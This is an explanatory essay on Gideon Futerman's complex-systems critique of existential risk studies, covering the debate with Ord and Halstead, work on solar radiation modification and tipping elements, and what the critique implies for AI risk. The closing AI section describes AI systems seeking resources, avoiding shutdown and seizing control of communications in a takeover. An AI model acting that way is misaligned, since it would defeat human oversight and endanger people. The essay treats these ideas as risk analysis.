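# Gideon Futerman's complex-systems critique of existential risk studies and what it implies for AI

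## Futerman's case against studying existential risks one at a time

Existential risk studies is a young research field that studies how humanity might die out or lose its civilisation, and how to prevent that. Its best-known book is *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential risk as one that threatens to permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a collapse from which nobody recovered, but not a war that killed billions and left survivors able to rebuild. Much of the field's funding and many of its researchers come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

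In November 2022 Gideon Futerman gave a talk at EAGx Rotterdam, an EA conference, arguing that the movement was studying existential risk too narrowly. He posted the script online as *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022). Futerman had spent that summer on a research fellowship with the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. He was studying whether solar radiation modification, which would reflect a little sunlight away from the Earth to reduce warming, would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. He called the script a conversation starter and said very little of the thinking in it was originally his.

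Futerman used "existential risk" more broadly than Ord. He took his definition from *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which counts human extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with them. Unlike Ord's, this definition includes collapses that might later reverse. Any dispute between Futerman and Ord over climate change, for example, is therefore partly about which events count as existential risks.

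### The simple approach

EA organisations often choose between problems by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a response to the book's sixth chapter by four participants in an EA criticism exercise, explains that Ord treats a risk's importance as the amount it adds to total existential risk. Where nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, he recommends dividing resources in proportion to those amounts. Ord estimates them separately for each hazard over the coming century, such as 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers. He warns that the figures show only the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes.

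Futerman saw the same habit in EA's institutions. His fellowship sorted its researchers into AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and a miscellaneous group. The Rotterdam conference's app had two categories for AI and one each for nuclear security, climate and biosecurity, but none for vulnerabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. A book, a fellowship and an app are thin evidence about a whole field, but others report the same pattern. Beard and colleagues observe that most studies treat existential risk as a set of distinct threats. *Global systemic risk*, a report page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also says that researchers typically study the drivers of global catastrophe separately.

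Futerman calls studying existential risks one at a time the "simple approach." Its practitioners identify the most important hazards and look for tractable and neglected ways to reduce them. They treat the hazards as nearly independent, so that "what is the biggest existential risk?" has an answer. They rely on forecasts, thought experiments, small models such as those in game theory, and explicit chains of cause and effect that end in everyone's death. Futerman traces this style to analytic philosophy more than to empirical science, and thinks it assumes that sufficiently rational people with enough information could largely predict the future.

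Futerman acknowledges that studying risks one at a time makes progress easier. He compares the approach to Newtonian physics, which works well across a wide range of problems but fails outside that range. He objects that EA has almost no other approach. The alternative, which he calls the complex approach, starts from a world in which finance, food, trade and climate depend on one another, and treats existential risk as emerging from those connections.

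### From a list of risks to contributors to risk

Futerman begins by defining risk as a potential for harm, as distinct from the harmful event. He follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in dividing the drivers of risk into hazards, vulnerabilities, exposures and responses. For someone with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Futerman's example doesn't include a response, but using an adrenaline injector would be one. Responses can also make matters worse, as when a friend panics and hides the injector. This happens on a global scale too. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments that restrict food exports during a price shock usually push prices up further.

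Futerman thinks the simple approach conflates risk with hazard and downplays the other contributors to risk. Taking those contributors seriously gives people more ways to help. Besides trying to prevent each pandemic or war, they can find and strengthen the points where a failure would spread widely, even before they know which shock will come.

A defender of Ord can reply that *The Precipice* already addresses this, since it discusses risk factors, which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by an EA careers organisation, Ord estimates that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to total existential risk. Futerman welcomes the category but thinks the distinction between direct and indirect risk fails under scrutiny. He first imagines a nuclear war that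 leaves one survivor, who then trips over a rock and falls off a cliff, and asks whether the war or the rock was the direct risk. He admits this example is absurd, and his better one is a deadly pandemic that can spread only because of international trade. Governments cut transport in response, climate change has already weakened harvests, and famine follows. Neither the disease nor the famine would have ended civilisation alone, but together they do.

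In Futerman's example, preventing either the pandemic or the famine would have averted the collapse. Each is therefore responsible for the whole of this risk, and their shares add up to twice the total. Ord's way of measuring a risk factor still works, because one can still ask how far total risk would fall if great powers stopped threatening each other. His rule of dividing money in proportion to each risk's share is hard to apply, because the shares no longer have a unique value. The example is therefore a stronger objection to ranked lists of risks than to the idea of an indirect risk.

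He also objects that analysts stop too early. They may check whether a hazard could kill everyone, then whether it could trigger something else that would, and go no further. Futerman cites a long report on climate change by the EA researcher John Halstead as a model of this method. Many connections are several steps away from the hazard, and he doubts that one person reasoning carefully can follow them all.

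Futerman argues that failures can cascade, each making the next more likely. This is his answer to the usual defence of stopping the analysis early, which is that direct effects are much larger than remote ones. In March 2021, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal, and the lost trade ran to billions of dollars. The financial crisis of 2008 spread from institution to institution. Lara Mani, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, has looked for places where cables, shipping lanes and other infrastructure cluster near volcanoes, so that a modest eruption could do worldwide damage. Smaller shocks are also more common than large ones, so if the global system can magnify them, looking only for enormous hazards misses most of the shocks that could start a catastrophe.

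Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, it rolls back. A hard enough push, or an ordinary push when the valley has grown shallow, carries it over the ridge, and the system's own feedbacks then take it down the other side. They suggest that three long trends have made the valley shallower: tighter connections, less diversity (much of the world's food comes from a few grains, companies and countries), and dependence on technology that no single person understands. They do not claim that connection is simply bad. Tying a hundred ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but it also means that any fall brings down all of them.

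None of these examples came close to ending civilisation. Ships were soon using the canal again, and the 2008 financial crisis led to a long recession. The examples show that shocks can grow, but not whether anything would stop them before they reached the scale that concerns Futerman. He does not claim to know, and says that the thresholds cannot be known in advance.

He therefore wants researchers to speak of contributors to a single overall risk instead of separate "risks". He also prefers foresight to forecasting. Forecasters estimate how probable a future is, while foresight explores a range of possible futures without assigning probabilities. In one foresight exercise, ParEvo, experts write branching storylines together. Any one storyline is so specific that its probability is practically zero, but a collection of them may reveal recurring weaknesses.

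Beard and colleagues, the source of Futerman's definition, only partly support him here. Their review of 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard gives ample reason to distrust such figures. For example, two analyses used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. But Beard and colleagues also insist that people who must set priorities or compare dangers need quantified risks, and they want researchers to feed scenarios into an integrated assessment.

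### Two hazards, one at a time and together

Simple arithmetic can settle part of the dispute over separate hazards. By Futerman's account, Ord argues in *The Precipice* that one catastrophe is more likely than two or more at once. In an illustration with invented numbers, hazards A and B each have a 1% chance of striking in a century. Civilisation ends 1 time in 1,000 if only one strikes, and 1 time in 10 if both do.

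If A and B are independent, the chance of both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and the chance that they jointly lead to collapse is a tenth of that, or 0.001%. If A instead raises the chance of B to 30%, while B's overall chance stays at 1%, the chance of both is 0.3% and the chance that they jointly lead to collapse is 0.03%.

| | Independent | A raises B to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one hazard strikes | 1.98% | 1.4% |
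| Both strike | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Collapse after one hazard alone | about 0.002% | 0.0014% |
| Collapse after both | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Ord's point holds in both columns: a single catastrophe is about 200 times as likely as a pair in the left column and nearly five times as likely in the right. But pairs can make up most of the danger. In the right column, they carry about 21 times as much risk as single catastrophes. With these severities, pairs carry more risk once A doubles B's chance from 1% to 2%.

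The result depends just as heavily on how much worse two disasters are than one. If the pair ended civilisation only 1 time in 500, twice as often as a single hazard, the joint route in the right column would contribute 0.0006%, less than half of what the single hazards contribute. The argument therefore depends on whether hazards both make one another more likely and multiply one another's damage. There is some geological evidence that they can. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, attributes the severity of some past mass extinctions to several stresses that reinforced one another, and predicts that most present-day catastrophes would not drive humanity extinct on their own.

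This calculation is itself a simple model. It shows that assuming independence can badly understate risk, but an analyst who favours Ord's methods could fix the mistake by estimating two more numbers. Arithmetic cannot settle Futerman's more ambitious claim that the real world has too many hazards, and too many paths between them, for anyone to estimate those numbers with any confidence.

### Where the argument comes from

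Most of these ideas predate the talk. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by Liu, Lauta and Maas, argued that existential outcomes may arise from social vulnerabilities and from interacting processes that each look too minor to merit attention. Beard and colleagues wrote that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to limit it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim proposed that a certain kind of complexity makes societies so fragile that the fragility is itself a source of existential risk. Manheim also suggested that this risk is neglected because people find a specific disaster easier to picture than an interplay of failures.

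For climate change, Futerman relies on *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, for the idea that warming could strain food, water and the economy at the same time until the failures merge. This differs from one failure setting off another, because a shared stress makes all of them more likely at once, but it also violates the assumption of independence. Kemp and colleagues call catastrophic climate change a dangerously underexplored topic and set out a research agenda, including a question about how vulnerable societies are to cascades through conflict, political instability and finance. The paper therefore supports studying the risk, but it is limited as evidence because it does not establish how large the risk is.

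Research on "polycrisis", a word Futerman does not use in the talk, addresses the same concern. Arnscheidt and colleagues quote Michael Lawrence and others, who define it as the "causal entanglement of global crises in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects". The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) sets out a procedure for applying the idea. Analysts separate slow stresses, such as growing inequality, from the triggers that set off a crisis. They then draw how stresses, triggers and crises in several systems affect one another over time, and mark the loops through which these interactions can reinforce themselves. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025) bases its method on two recent crises in food and energy.

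Until recently, this literature and the study of existential risk had little contact. Polycrisis researchers knew a lot about how shocks spread but seldom considered outcomes as bad as global collapse, and apart from climate change they said little about particular hazards. Arnscheidt and colleagues, whose co-authors include Beard, Kemp, Mani and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, tried to join the two fields. They too recommend speaking of "risk" rather than "risks". Their framework has four parts: hazards, vulnerabilities, the amplification that turns a shock into a catastrophe, and latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. By then, three years after the talk, the complex approach had a clearer vocabulary, but its advocates were still asking for better tools. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that talk of "the global system" can hide the particular companies and governments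 that create hazards, and that a framework built on hazards striking with some probability still handles slow or tangled causes poorly.

### Pluralism and the problem of priorities

Futerman asks EA to adopt pluralism rather than replace one approach with the other. By pluralism he means funding and using several methods side by side, including some that a funder expects to fail. He distinguishes this from openness to criticism, because a funder who says "change my mind" still decides what counts as a good reason. Futerman wants funders to give up some of that power, because evidence about existential risk is so sparse that prior assumptions determine many of the answers, and most of the money currently goes where a few people's assumptions direct it.

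The philosopher Adrian Currie makes the supporting argument in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018). Currie pictures research as a search across a landscape whose peaks are important findings. A cold search covers nearby ground methodically, while a hot search jumps to distant places that look unpromising given the searcher's prior beliefs. Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches because careers depend on the approval of peers and grants go to projects with predictable results, and that centralised funding adds to the effect.

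Currie thinks existential risk calls for hot ones. The events have no precedent, and the systems involved are "wild", meaning that their parts are hard to study separately and outside shocks keep disturbing them. Researchers do not even know which questions to ask or which disciplines will matter. Currie compares them to palaeontologists, who work from scraps of evidence and succeed by being "methodological omnivores", using any technique that suits the case.

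Currie argues that a research community can explore widely even if every member is cautious, provided that the members start from very different beliefs. This fits Futerman's proposal especially well. EA would need to fund people who start from different beliefs, but existing researchers such as Ord would not have to become complexity theorists.

Futerman borrows his picture of how the approaches might share the work from Sandberg, who imagines existential risk as a network. The densely connected core is too complex to separate into parts. Further out there are fewer links, and researchers can study how particular hazards compound. At the sparse outer edge, they can study hazards one at a time. The boundaries are debatable, since some researchers have tried to quantify the connected part as well. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) models it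 using experts' judgements of how likely each risk is and how strongly it influences the others.

How much attention each approach deserves depends on where most of the danger lies in Sandberg's network. Futerman thinks the answer is "probably axiomatic more than anything else", a matter of how one sees the world. But elsewhere in the talk he says the differences are mainly cultural and warns against his own "grandstanding" about axioms. The two-hazard example suggests he conceded too much, because how often one disaster raises the chance of another is partly a question of fact, even if the facts are hard to get.

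Futerman's last concession is the most awkward for an EA audience. The movement exists to find the best use of limited money, but a funder who backs a project it expects to fail must turn down one it ranks higher. Futerman said he had no answer to this and that there may not be one. Currie offers a partial answer. When researchers know very little about the possible approaches, trying a very different one may be no riskier than staying close to familiar ones, so a funder whose rankings are mostly guesswork loses little by departing from them. This doesn't settle how much of a budget should go to lower-ranked projects, and Currie left the design of better incentives to later work.

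## How existential-risk researchers replied, and what the approach has produced

Ord replied in the comments the morning after Futerman posted his script, *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, on the EA Forum. He agreed that the field needs both approaches and called a fight between them misguided. But he would add complexity to a model only to fix a glaring fault. Reality is always more complex than any model of it, so pointing out a missing connection is not enough to show that it should be added. The addition has to improve accuracy enough to outweigh making the model harder to use and explain, and more likely to overfit, or match accidents in the data instead of the underlying pattern. Ord said he was happy to wait for advocates of complex models to point to important results.

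He also thinks simple models help a field to learn, because they can produce clear insights that one researcher can explain and another can check. A complex model tends to improve its user's intuitions, but a colleague may have to spend just as long with the model to check them. Futerman granted this advantage in his reply to Halstead, but he distrusts simple models as evidence that something is *not* a major danger. A simple model that contains a route to catastrophe gives researchers something to check, but if it contains no such route, the modeller may have left one out.

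Haydn Belfield, another existential-risk researcher, offered Ord a result from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who had studied how well island nations would withstand a range of catastrophes. They found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and that it had closed its only oil refinery. Someone working through a list of hazards might have missed the refinery, which matters in any disaster that cuts off imported fuel. The finding is useful, though modest by Ord's standard. One person can follow the chain from refinery to lorry to shop, and a refinery helps only if the country also has crude oil. Boyd and Wilson reached this finding by asking what a country depends on, which a researcher who favours simple models could also ask.

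Martijn Klop endorsed Futerman's message but worried that it was too easy to agree with, since nobody denies that studying complex phenomena requires complexity. He wanted it "testable and quantitative soon". He asked Futerman to take a model from complexity science, such as a network model or a simulation of many interacting agents, and show that it explains something other models cannot or outperforms them. Futerman did not answer him in the thread. Another commenter, Naryan, suggested that Klop was asking for the unpredictable to be put in predictable terms, which loses some of the meaning. Naryan may be right, but if no test could count against the complex approach, a funder cannot tell good research that uses it from bad.

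David Manheim complained instead that Futerman was telling his readers what they already believed. People who work on existential risk already know how complicated it is, he wrote, while newcomers skim *The Precipice* and ignore its footnotes and cautions. Manheim, who has worked on fragility himself, is a good example of such a researcher, but Halstead is a weaker one, because he had researched climate risk for six years and still rejected much of Futerman's case.

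### The exchange with Halstead

Halstead and Futerman argued in the comments for about six weeks. In the talk, Futerman had said Halstead didn't think cascades were worth investigating. Halstead replied that much of his climate report was about cascades, including a path from climate change through civil conflict and political instability to war between states. Futerman thought such paths were too short and too neatly defined. Halstead had covered the causes of war listed in textbooks, and asked Futerman which ones he had missed.

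Halstead and Futerman disagreed first about economic models, which add up the damage from climate change to farming, coasts, health and work. Halstead said that these models put the loss at about 1 to 5% of GDP compared with a world without climate change, and that people would still be richer than they are today because economies grow. Futerman answered that the models work well near present conditions but poorly at the extremes that matter for existential risk. Halstead accepted that this had been a good objection when warming of more than 6°C seemed a real possibility. But by 2022, he said, researchers expected about 2.5°C on current policies, with a 1 to 5% chance of 4°C. Many of them had also studied 5°C, and a 2019 estimate by Takakura that covered a wide range of damage still came to a loss of only about 5%.

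Futerman then pointed out that society's vulnerability, like warming, could turn out far worse than expected, and he thought the models handled it badly. He is right that a central estimate of 5% cannot rule out a small chance of something much worse, though the estimate is no reason to expect that outcome either. Halstead conceded that the models miss some tipping points, but he had looked at research on the likely effects of ice-sheet collapse and altered monsoons and found nothing close to an existential catastrophe.

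The two also disagreed about what history shows. Futerman pointed out that climate change had helped cause the collapse of many societies, and that climate had played a role in all five of the largest mass extinctions. Halstead replied that the collapses were local and mostly followed cooling, which ruined harvests in societies where over 90% of people farmed, and that the link between climate and collapse had broken down by the Industrial Revolution. He also found no elevated loss of species from climate change in the past 160 million years. The worst extinction, at the end of the Permian period, involved about 17°C of warming and gases that volcanoes released from salt deposits. Futerman countered that a connected world could suffer several large harvest failures at once, and that with so little evidence available, even an imperfect precedent should be given some weight. Halstead's argument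 about local collapses is stronger, because he can name what has changed since. The precedents support concern about food more than they support any estimate of global collapse.

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on how far people can safely disturb the climate, ecosystems and other parts of the Earth system. Halstead called them totally arbitrary. He noted that countries across Eurasia destroyed most of their original ecosystems after they took up farming, and no collapse followed. He would instead use expected value, multiplying the badness of each outcome by its probability. Futerman conceded that the limits are partly arbitrary but compared crossing them to walking into a dark forest, where someone who does not know what is inside has a reason to stop at the edge. He also asked where Halstead's probabilities would come from, and thought it reasonable to start with more than a 1%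 chance that leaving the conditions of the past 12,000 years would threaten humanity. This supports caution but doesn't justify the particular limits, because we can't tell from an arbitrary line how much danger lies beyond it.

Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Futerman holds that "this won't contribute to existential risk" needs more evidence than "this plausibly could". He suspected Halstead of demanding more evidence for climate change than for other dangers, and cited a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, who gave a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary part of the cause of human extinction by 2100. Halstead denied that they disagreed about standards of evidence. He said he had been unusually worried about climate change in 2016 and became less worried as he read the research. Futerman's rule is reasonable for deciding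 what to investigate, because the claim that something could plausibly contribute to existential risk is a weak one. For the same reason, meeting that standard doesn't show that the contribution is large.

Halstead's most damaging objection was that Futerman's argument proves too much. Many ordinary policy failures cost about as much as climate change by the usual economic measures. He listed eleven, including underpriced water, immigration restrictions, underinvestment in vaccines, bad monetary policy and the war on drugs. If climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to existential risk through cascades, each of these failures should do the same, in which case "doom is almost certain". He also could not see how such a fragile world had survived the 1920s, when countries were poorer and weather disasters killed far more people.

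Futerman accepted that the other failures might contribute to systemic risk. He added that the highly connected global economy is young, so an unlikely cascade could easily not have happened yet. His reasoning holds up, since a 5% risk per century would give the world about a 97% chance of getting through fifty years unharmed. Halstead's total is also too high. Eleven failures at 1 percentage point each add up to 11 points, well short of certainty, and if a catastrophe requires several failures at once, adding their risks counts it several times.

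But Futerman did not answer part of the objection. If an analyst can link almost any social problem to collapse through enough steps, such a link doesn't show which problem matters most. In his last comment, Halstead asked for one example of a cascade that would lead from climate change to catastrophe, and Futerman did not give one in the thread. Karim Jebari, another commenter, had come closest, with a mechanism but not a worked example. Like *Climate Endgame*, he pictured warming as a shared stress, and he added that beyond about 3.5°C it could also leave fewer resources to deal with each crisis.

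### How far apart the estimates are

Halstead gave no figure in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*'s comments beyond saying that his was very low. The other estimates measure different things.

| Source | Estimate for climate change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.1% | Humanity loses almost all its long-term potential |
| Ord | about 1% | Civilisation collapses deeply, usually with an eventual recovery |
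| Futerman | under 0.01 to 2 percentage points | Addition to an overall existential risk of 0.01 to 10% |
| Superforecasters, cited by Futerman | 1% | Climate change is necessary, but not sufficient, for human extinction by 2100 |

Because Futerman's definition is broader, the fairest comparison is with Ord's 1%, which falls inside Futerman's range, so their numbers barely differ. Ord also said that climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct risk. If every permanent loss in Ord's first estimate resulted from a collapse in his second, he would expect about one collapse in ten to be permanent, and much of the apparent gap between him and Futerman would come from the collapses that are not. Another commenter, Nuño Sempere, thought Ord's 1% was too high.

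Futerman's estimate ranges from almost zero to about twenty times Ord's headline figure. He offered it reluctantly, because he denies that "existential risk due to X" is a meaningful quantity. He later said that climate change is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but he rejects Halstead's confidence that the chance is exceptionally small.

### Solar radiation modification as a test

Ord asked for results, and Futerman's own research on SRM is a fair place to look for them. The most studied form of SRM is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release reflective particles high in the atmosphere. This would cool the planet without removing any greenhouse gases, so operators would have to keep replacing the particles. If they stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive within a few years. This effect, called termination shock, is an example of latent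 risk. In a "double catastrophe", a scenario Futerman takes from the risk researcher Seth Baum, a war or pandemic wrecks the society that runs the programme, and the survivors then face rapid warming.

Tang and Kemp's *A Fate Worse Than Warming* (2021) was the fullest treatment of these dangers before the talk. They thought a small, well-coordinated programme would add negligible risk and that direct ecological catastrophe was highly unlikely. They were most concerned about latent risk, since a programme that hid a lot of warming would need nearly perfect governance for decades. They also judged that injection could plausibly make a nuclear war worse.

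Futerman doubted that last point. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth, while termination would warm it. In July 2022 he asked Robock (2022), an environmental scientist at Rutgers University, about this. If SRM were hiding 3°C of warming and a nuclear winter cooled the planet by 7°C, simply adding the two effects would leave the world about 4°C colder instead of 7°C. In August, Futerman (2022) shared rough calculations for a war that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The result pointed against a double catastrophe, though he described his model as about the simplest possible, said he was no aerosol expert and asked others to correct him. By the time of the talk, he thought SRM would probably make a nuclear winter slightly milder.

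This is only an early indication, and it depends on timing, because the warming would remain after the soot had cleared. It also does not weaken the scenario in which a pandemic stops the programme, since a pandemic produces no soot. Still, it corrected an assumption that interacting hazards must be worse together, a lesson Futerman drew himself. He got there by considering two hazards jointly, as the complex approach recommends, and then using a simple model of the kind Ord favours.

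In the next project, a foresight exercise, experts used ParEvo between November 2022 and January 2023 to write storylines about SRM from 2030 to 2050. Participants discussed the storylines at a workshop in Cambridge that March. Futerman and Beard's *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification* sorts the discussions into 14 linked themes. Every route to catastrophe that participants discussed included severe climate impacts, termination shock or conflict between states. In one, voters in a great power that has tolerated SRM blame it for a spell of extreme weather. Their government threatens war unless the operators stop, and the operators decide that termination is less dangerous than war. In another, rival states run separate programmes, each trying to prove that it controls the climate, and they cool the planet too much.

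In these storylines, what leaders and voters believe SRM has done may matter as much as what it has done, a factor that a physical model would omit. Futerman and Beard therefore recommend that armed forces stay out of SRM research, that China and the United States do some of it together, and that researchers avoid exaggerating how precisely anyone could control the climate. They also report that playing down SRM might make conflict less likely but would hide questions of power from the public.

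The workshop falls short as an answer to Ord and Halstead. The organisers encouraged participants to imagine dangerous futures, so the number they produced is no evidence of how likely any of them is. Futerman and Beard decline to judge whether SRM would raise or lower catastrophic risk overall. They also acknowledge that participants said little about how climate change or termination shock would lead to a global catastrophe, which is the step Halstead had asked about. They attribute this partly to a lack of research and recommend more work on cascades.

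### The 2025 review of tipping elements

In the talk, Futerman said he and colleagues had begun to investigate whether SRM could keep the Earth from crossing tipping points. That work led to a review, *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements* (Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025). A tipping element is a part of the Earth system that, once pushed past a threshold, keeps changing through its own feedbacks. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster.

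Futerman and colleagues covered 15 elements, a few of which may have no true threshold:

- **Ice and frozen ground:** the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, mountain glaciers, winter and summer sea ice, northern permafrost, and methane frozen into the seabed.
- **Oceans and atmosphere:** the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, two related parts of the ocean circulation, and low clouds over subtropical seas.
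- **Living systems:** the Amazon, tropical coral reefs, northern conifer forests, and the linked rivers and habitats between the Himalayas and the Sundarbans mangroves.

Few studies had directly simulated SRM's effect on tipping, so the reviewers identified the drivers that push each element towards its threshold, such as warmer air or less rain. They then used theory and existing models to judge how much of each driver SRM would cancel. They called compensation partial if SRM cancelled 25 to 75% of a driver, and effective if it cancelled 75 to 125%, then weighed the drivers against one another to judge the overall effect. They assumed a favourable programme, with fairly even cooling that holds global temperature at a target such as 1.5°C until carbon removal takes over. They compared this with the same emissions without SRM.

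They judged that SRM would at least partly offset the drivers of nine elements. For the Amazon and one part of the Atlantic circulation, it might have no effect. For the other four, they could not tell whether SRM would help or harm. SRM would tend to help more where air temperature is the main driver. Greenland melts mainly from above, so cooler air would help. Warm seawater melts Antarctica from below, and the ocean responds slowly to cooling. SRM might also reduce the snowfall that replaces lost ice, so it could leave Antarctica worse off.

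The uncertainty was considerable or very large for 13 of the 15 tipping elements, and none had a strong evidence base. Futerman and colleagues call most of their judgements hypotheses that need further research. They advise against keeping SRM in reserve for an emergency, because reversing a change that has begun is much harder than preventing it. They also complicate the usual fear of termination shock, because most of the elements respond to how warm it gets and for how long, not to how quickly it warms. A sudden stop might therefore not change their chance of tipping compared with never having used SRM. Many ecosystems are an exception, and a sudden stop after decades of SRM would almost certainly tip some of them.

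The review covers a subject that belongs to the complex approach, but it mostly treats one element at a time. Its main table has a row for each element, and the reviewers did not simulate all 15 together or estimate the chance that one would set off the rest. The review does include connections between elements when it discusses what drives each one. For example, Greenland's meltwater weakens the Atlantic circulation. A collapse of that circulation would probably bring more rain to much of the Amazon, so by protecting the circulation, SRM would prevent a change that might have helped the forest. An analyst who studied the two separately would miss this effect. The reviewers also offer a new hypothesis that the whole system from the Himalayas to the Sundarbans could tip together because its parts share the same water, but they could not say how SRM would affect it.

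Ord could reasonably count the review as an important result, since it answers a question that matters in a form others can check. It does not show that he should change his methods, because it starts with separate elements and adds connections where there is a reason to, much as he recommends. It also leaves out politics, which it calls arguably the most concerning source of uncertainty. Futerman said in 2022 that researchers would eventually need to weigh all the ways SRM increases risk against all the ways it reduces it. Neither the workshop, which covered the politics, nor the review, which covered the physics, combined the two. Klop's request for a complexity model that outperforms a simpler one is also unmet, since both projects relied mainly on expert judgement.

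Among existential-risk researchers, the vocabulary of the complex-systems approach has spread further than its methods. The term "latent risk", for example, appears both in Tang and Kemp's work on SRM and in Arnscheidt and colleagues' framework. Other critics within EA have repeated Futerman's complaint about conference categories. Belfield suggested that the older categories persist partly because governments, academic fields and campaign groups also use them. Specialists in nuclear weapons barely deal with specialists in biological weapons, so a researcher who wants to influence either group usually has to approach them about a single hazard. He thought that studying shared vulnerabilities could bring in new allies, such as the British ministry responsible for food.

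## Whether the argument changes the priority of AI risk

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman argues that effective altruists' usual reason for worrying about AI already fits the complex approach, not that AI matters less than they think. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, could improve its own design, and that each improvement would make the next one easier. This feedback loop, called an intelligence explosion, would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Futerman describes this as a threshold beyond which the effects are unknown but probably very dangerous.

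Futerman noted that EAs rarely dismiss this as hand-waving, because they accept that they cannot fully understand the system involved. For climate change, however, they ask for a worked-out path to catastrophe. He found this difference slightly strange and thought it came more from culture than from logic.

He has found a real inconsistency, but the two cases are not quite alike. People who fear superintelligence have a theory of what it would pursue, even though they cannot say how it would act. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the theory as two claims: that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, and that nearly every final goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict the result without knowing what moves the grandmaster will make. Climate change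 has no goals, so an unknown mechanism leaves a bigger gap in the argument that it is an existential risk.

This theory also lets critics treat AI risk in the simple way, as a chain of steps to check one by one. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checked the steps from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, in which an AI's goals conflict with human survival. El Louadi was sceptical, but used evidence only up to 2025.

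Complexity can also be used to argue against worrying about AI. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of disagreements about AI risk, argue that extinction scenarios are implausible because they rely on overly simple models of AI development, and real complex systems are too unpredictable for such models. But that unpredictability would also prevent anyone from being confident that such a system is safe.

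### Cascades and the ranking of causes

Halstead, who was already disputing Futerman's view of climate change, asked why cascades would change the ranking of the top causes. AI and widely available biological weapons could set off cascades too.

His objection is sound but limited. If cascades doubled the risk from every hazard, their ranking would stay the same. It would change only if cascades added much more risk to the lower-ranked hazards. Climate change might be one of these, because it strains food, water and the economy at once. But AI could also strain many systems at once if banks, power companies and armies all came to depend on it.

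Futerman replied that his approach also covers AI and biological risk, and that he wanted to add a way of studying existential risk, not to argue only about climate change. So he did not claim that the complex approach makes AI a lower priority. He then asked why Halstead seemed willing to accept more speculative evidence about AI and biology, such as forecasts over long periods for which there is no track record, and whether this was because climate change offers more evidence to work with.

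Halstead answered for biology that anyone who reads about trends in the cost of gene synthesis can see within 30 minutes how it could cause a global catastrophe in the coming decades. He gave no such answer for AI. Trends in AI capability are also easy to find, but people disagree about whether greater capability would lead to catastrophe.

Futerman's argument may change how funders divide their money, even if it doesn't change how the risks are ranked. The right amount to spend on fixing weak points that leave society exposed to many hazards depends partly on whether those fixes would reduce the risk from AI.

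### Whether a resilient world is safer from AI

Three people argued about this in the comments on the talk. The first, who writes as titotal, complained that AI-risk researchers explain at length how an AI might gain power but say little about how it would then kill everyone. One scenario stops once the AI releases a weapon. But weapons can fail, titotal wrote, and nobody controls how an engineered disease evolves. A peaceful, well-prepared world might survive an attack that would destroy a world weakened by war and famine.

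Manheim, who takes fragility seriously as a source of existential risk, replied that titotal was mixing up two dangers, a catastrophe that people cause with AI's help and a misaligned AI far more capable than humans. Such an AI, he said, could control the communications its opponents depend on. He compared preparing for particular threats to patching individual computer programs, which stops amateur hackers but not the US National Security Agency.

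The priority of AI risk depends heavily on which danger one has in mind, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The calculation treats risk as the chance that a hazard occurs multiplied by the chance that it then ends in catastrophe. Resilience lowers the second chance, and preventing dangerous AI from being built lowers the first.

| Illustration | Starting risk | With vulnerability halved | With the chance of the hazard halved |
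|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible AI | 10% × 20% = 2% | 10% × 10% = 1% | 5% × 20% = 1% |
| Superintelligence that no defence stops | 10% × 100% = 10% | 10% × 100% = 10% | 5% × 100% = 5% |
| Even odds of either kind | 10% × 60% = 6% | 10% × 55% = 5.5% | 5% × 60% = 3% |

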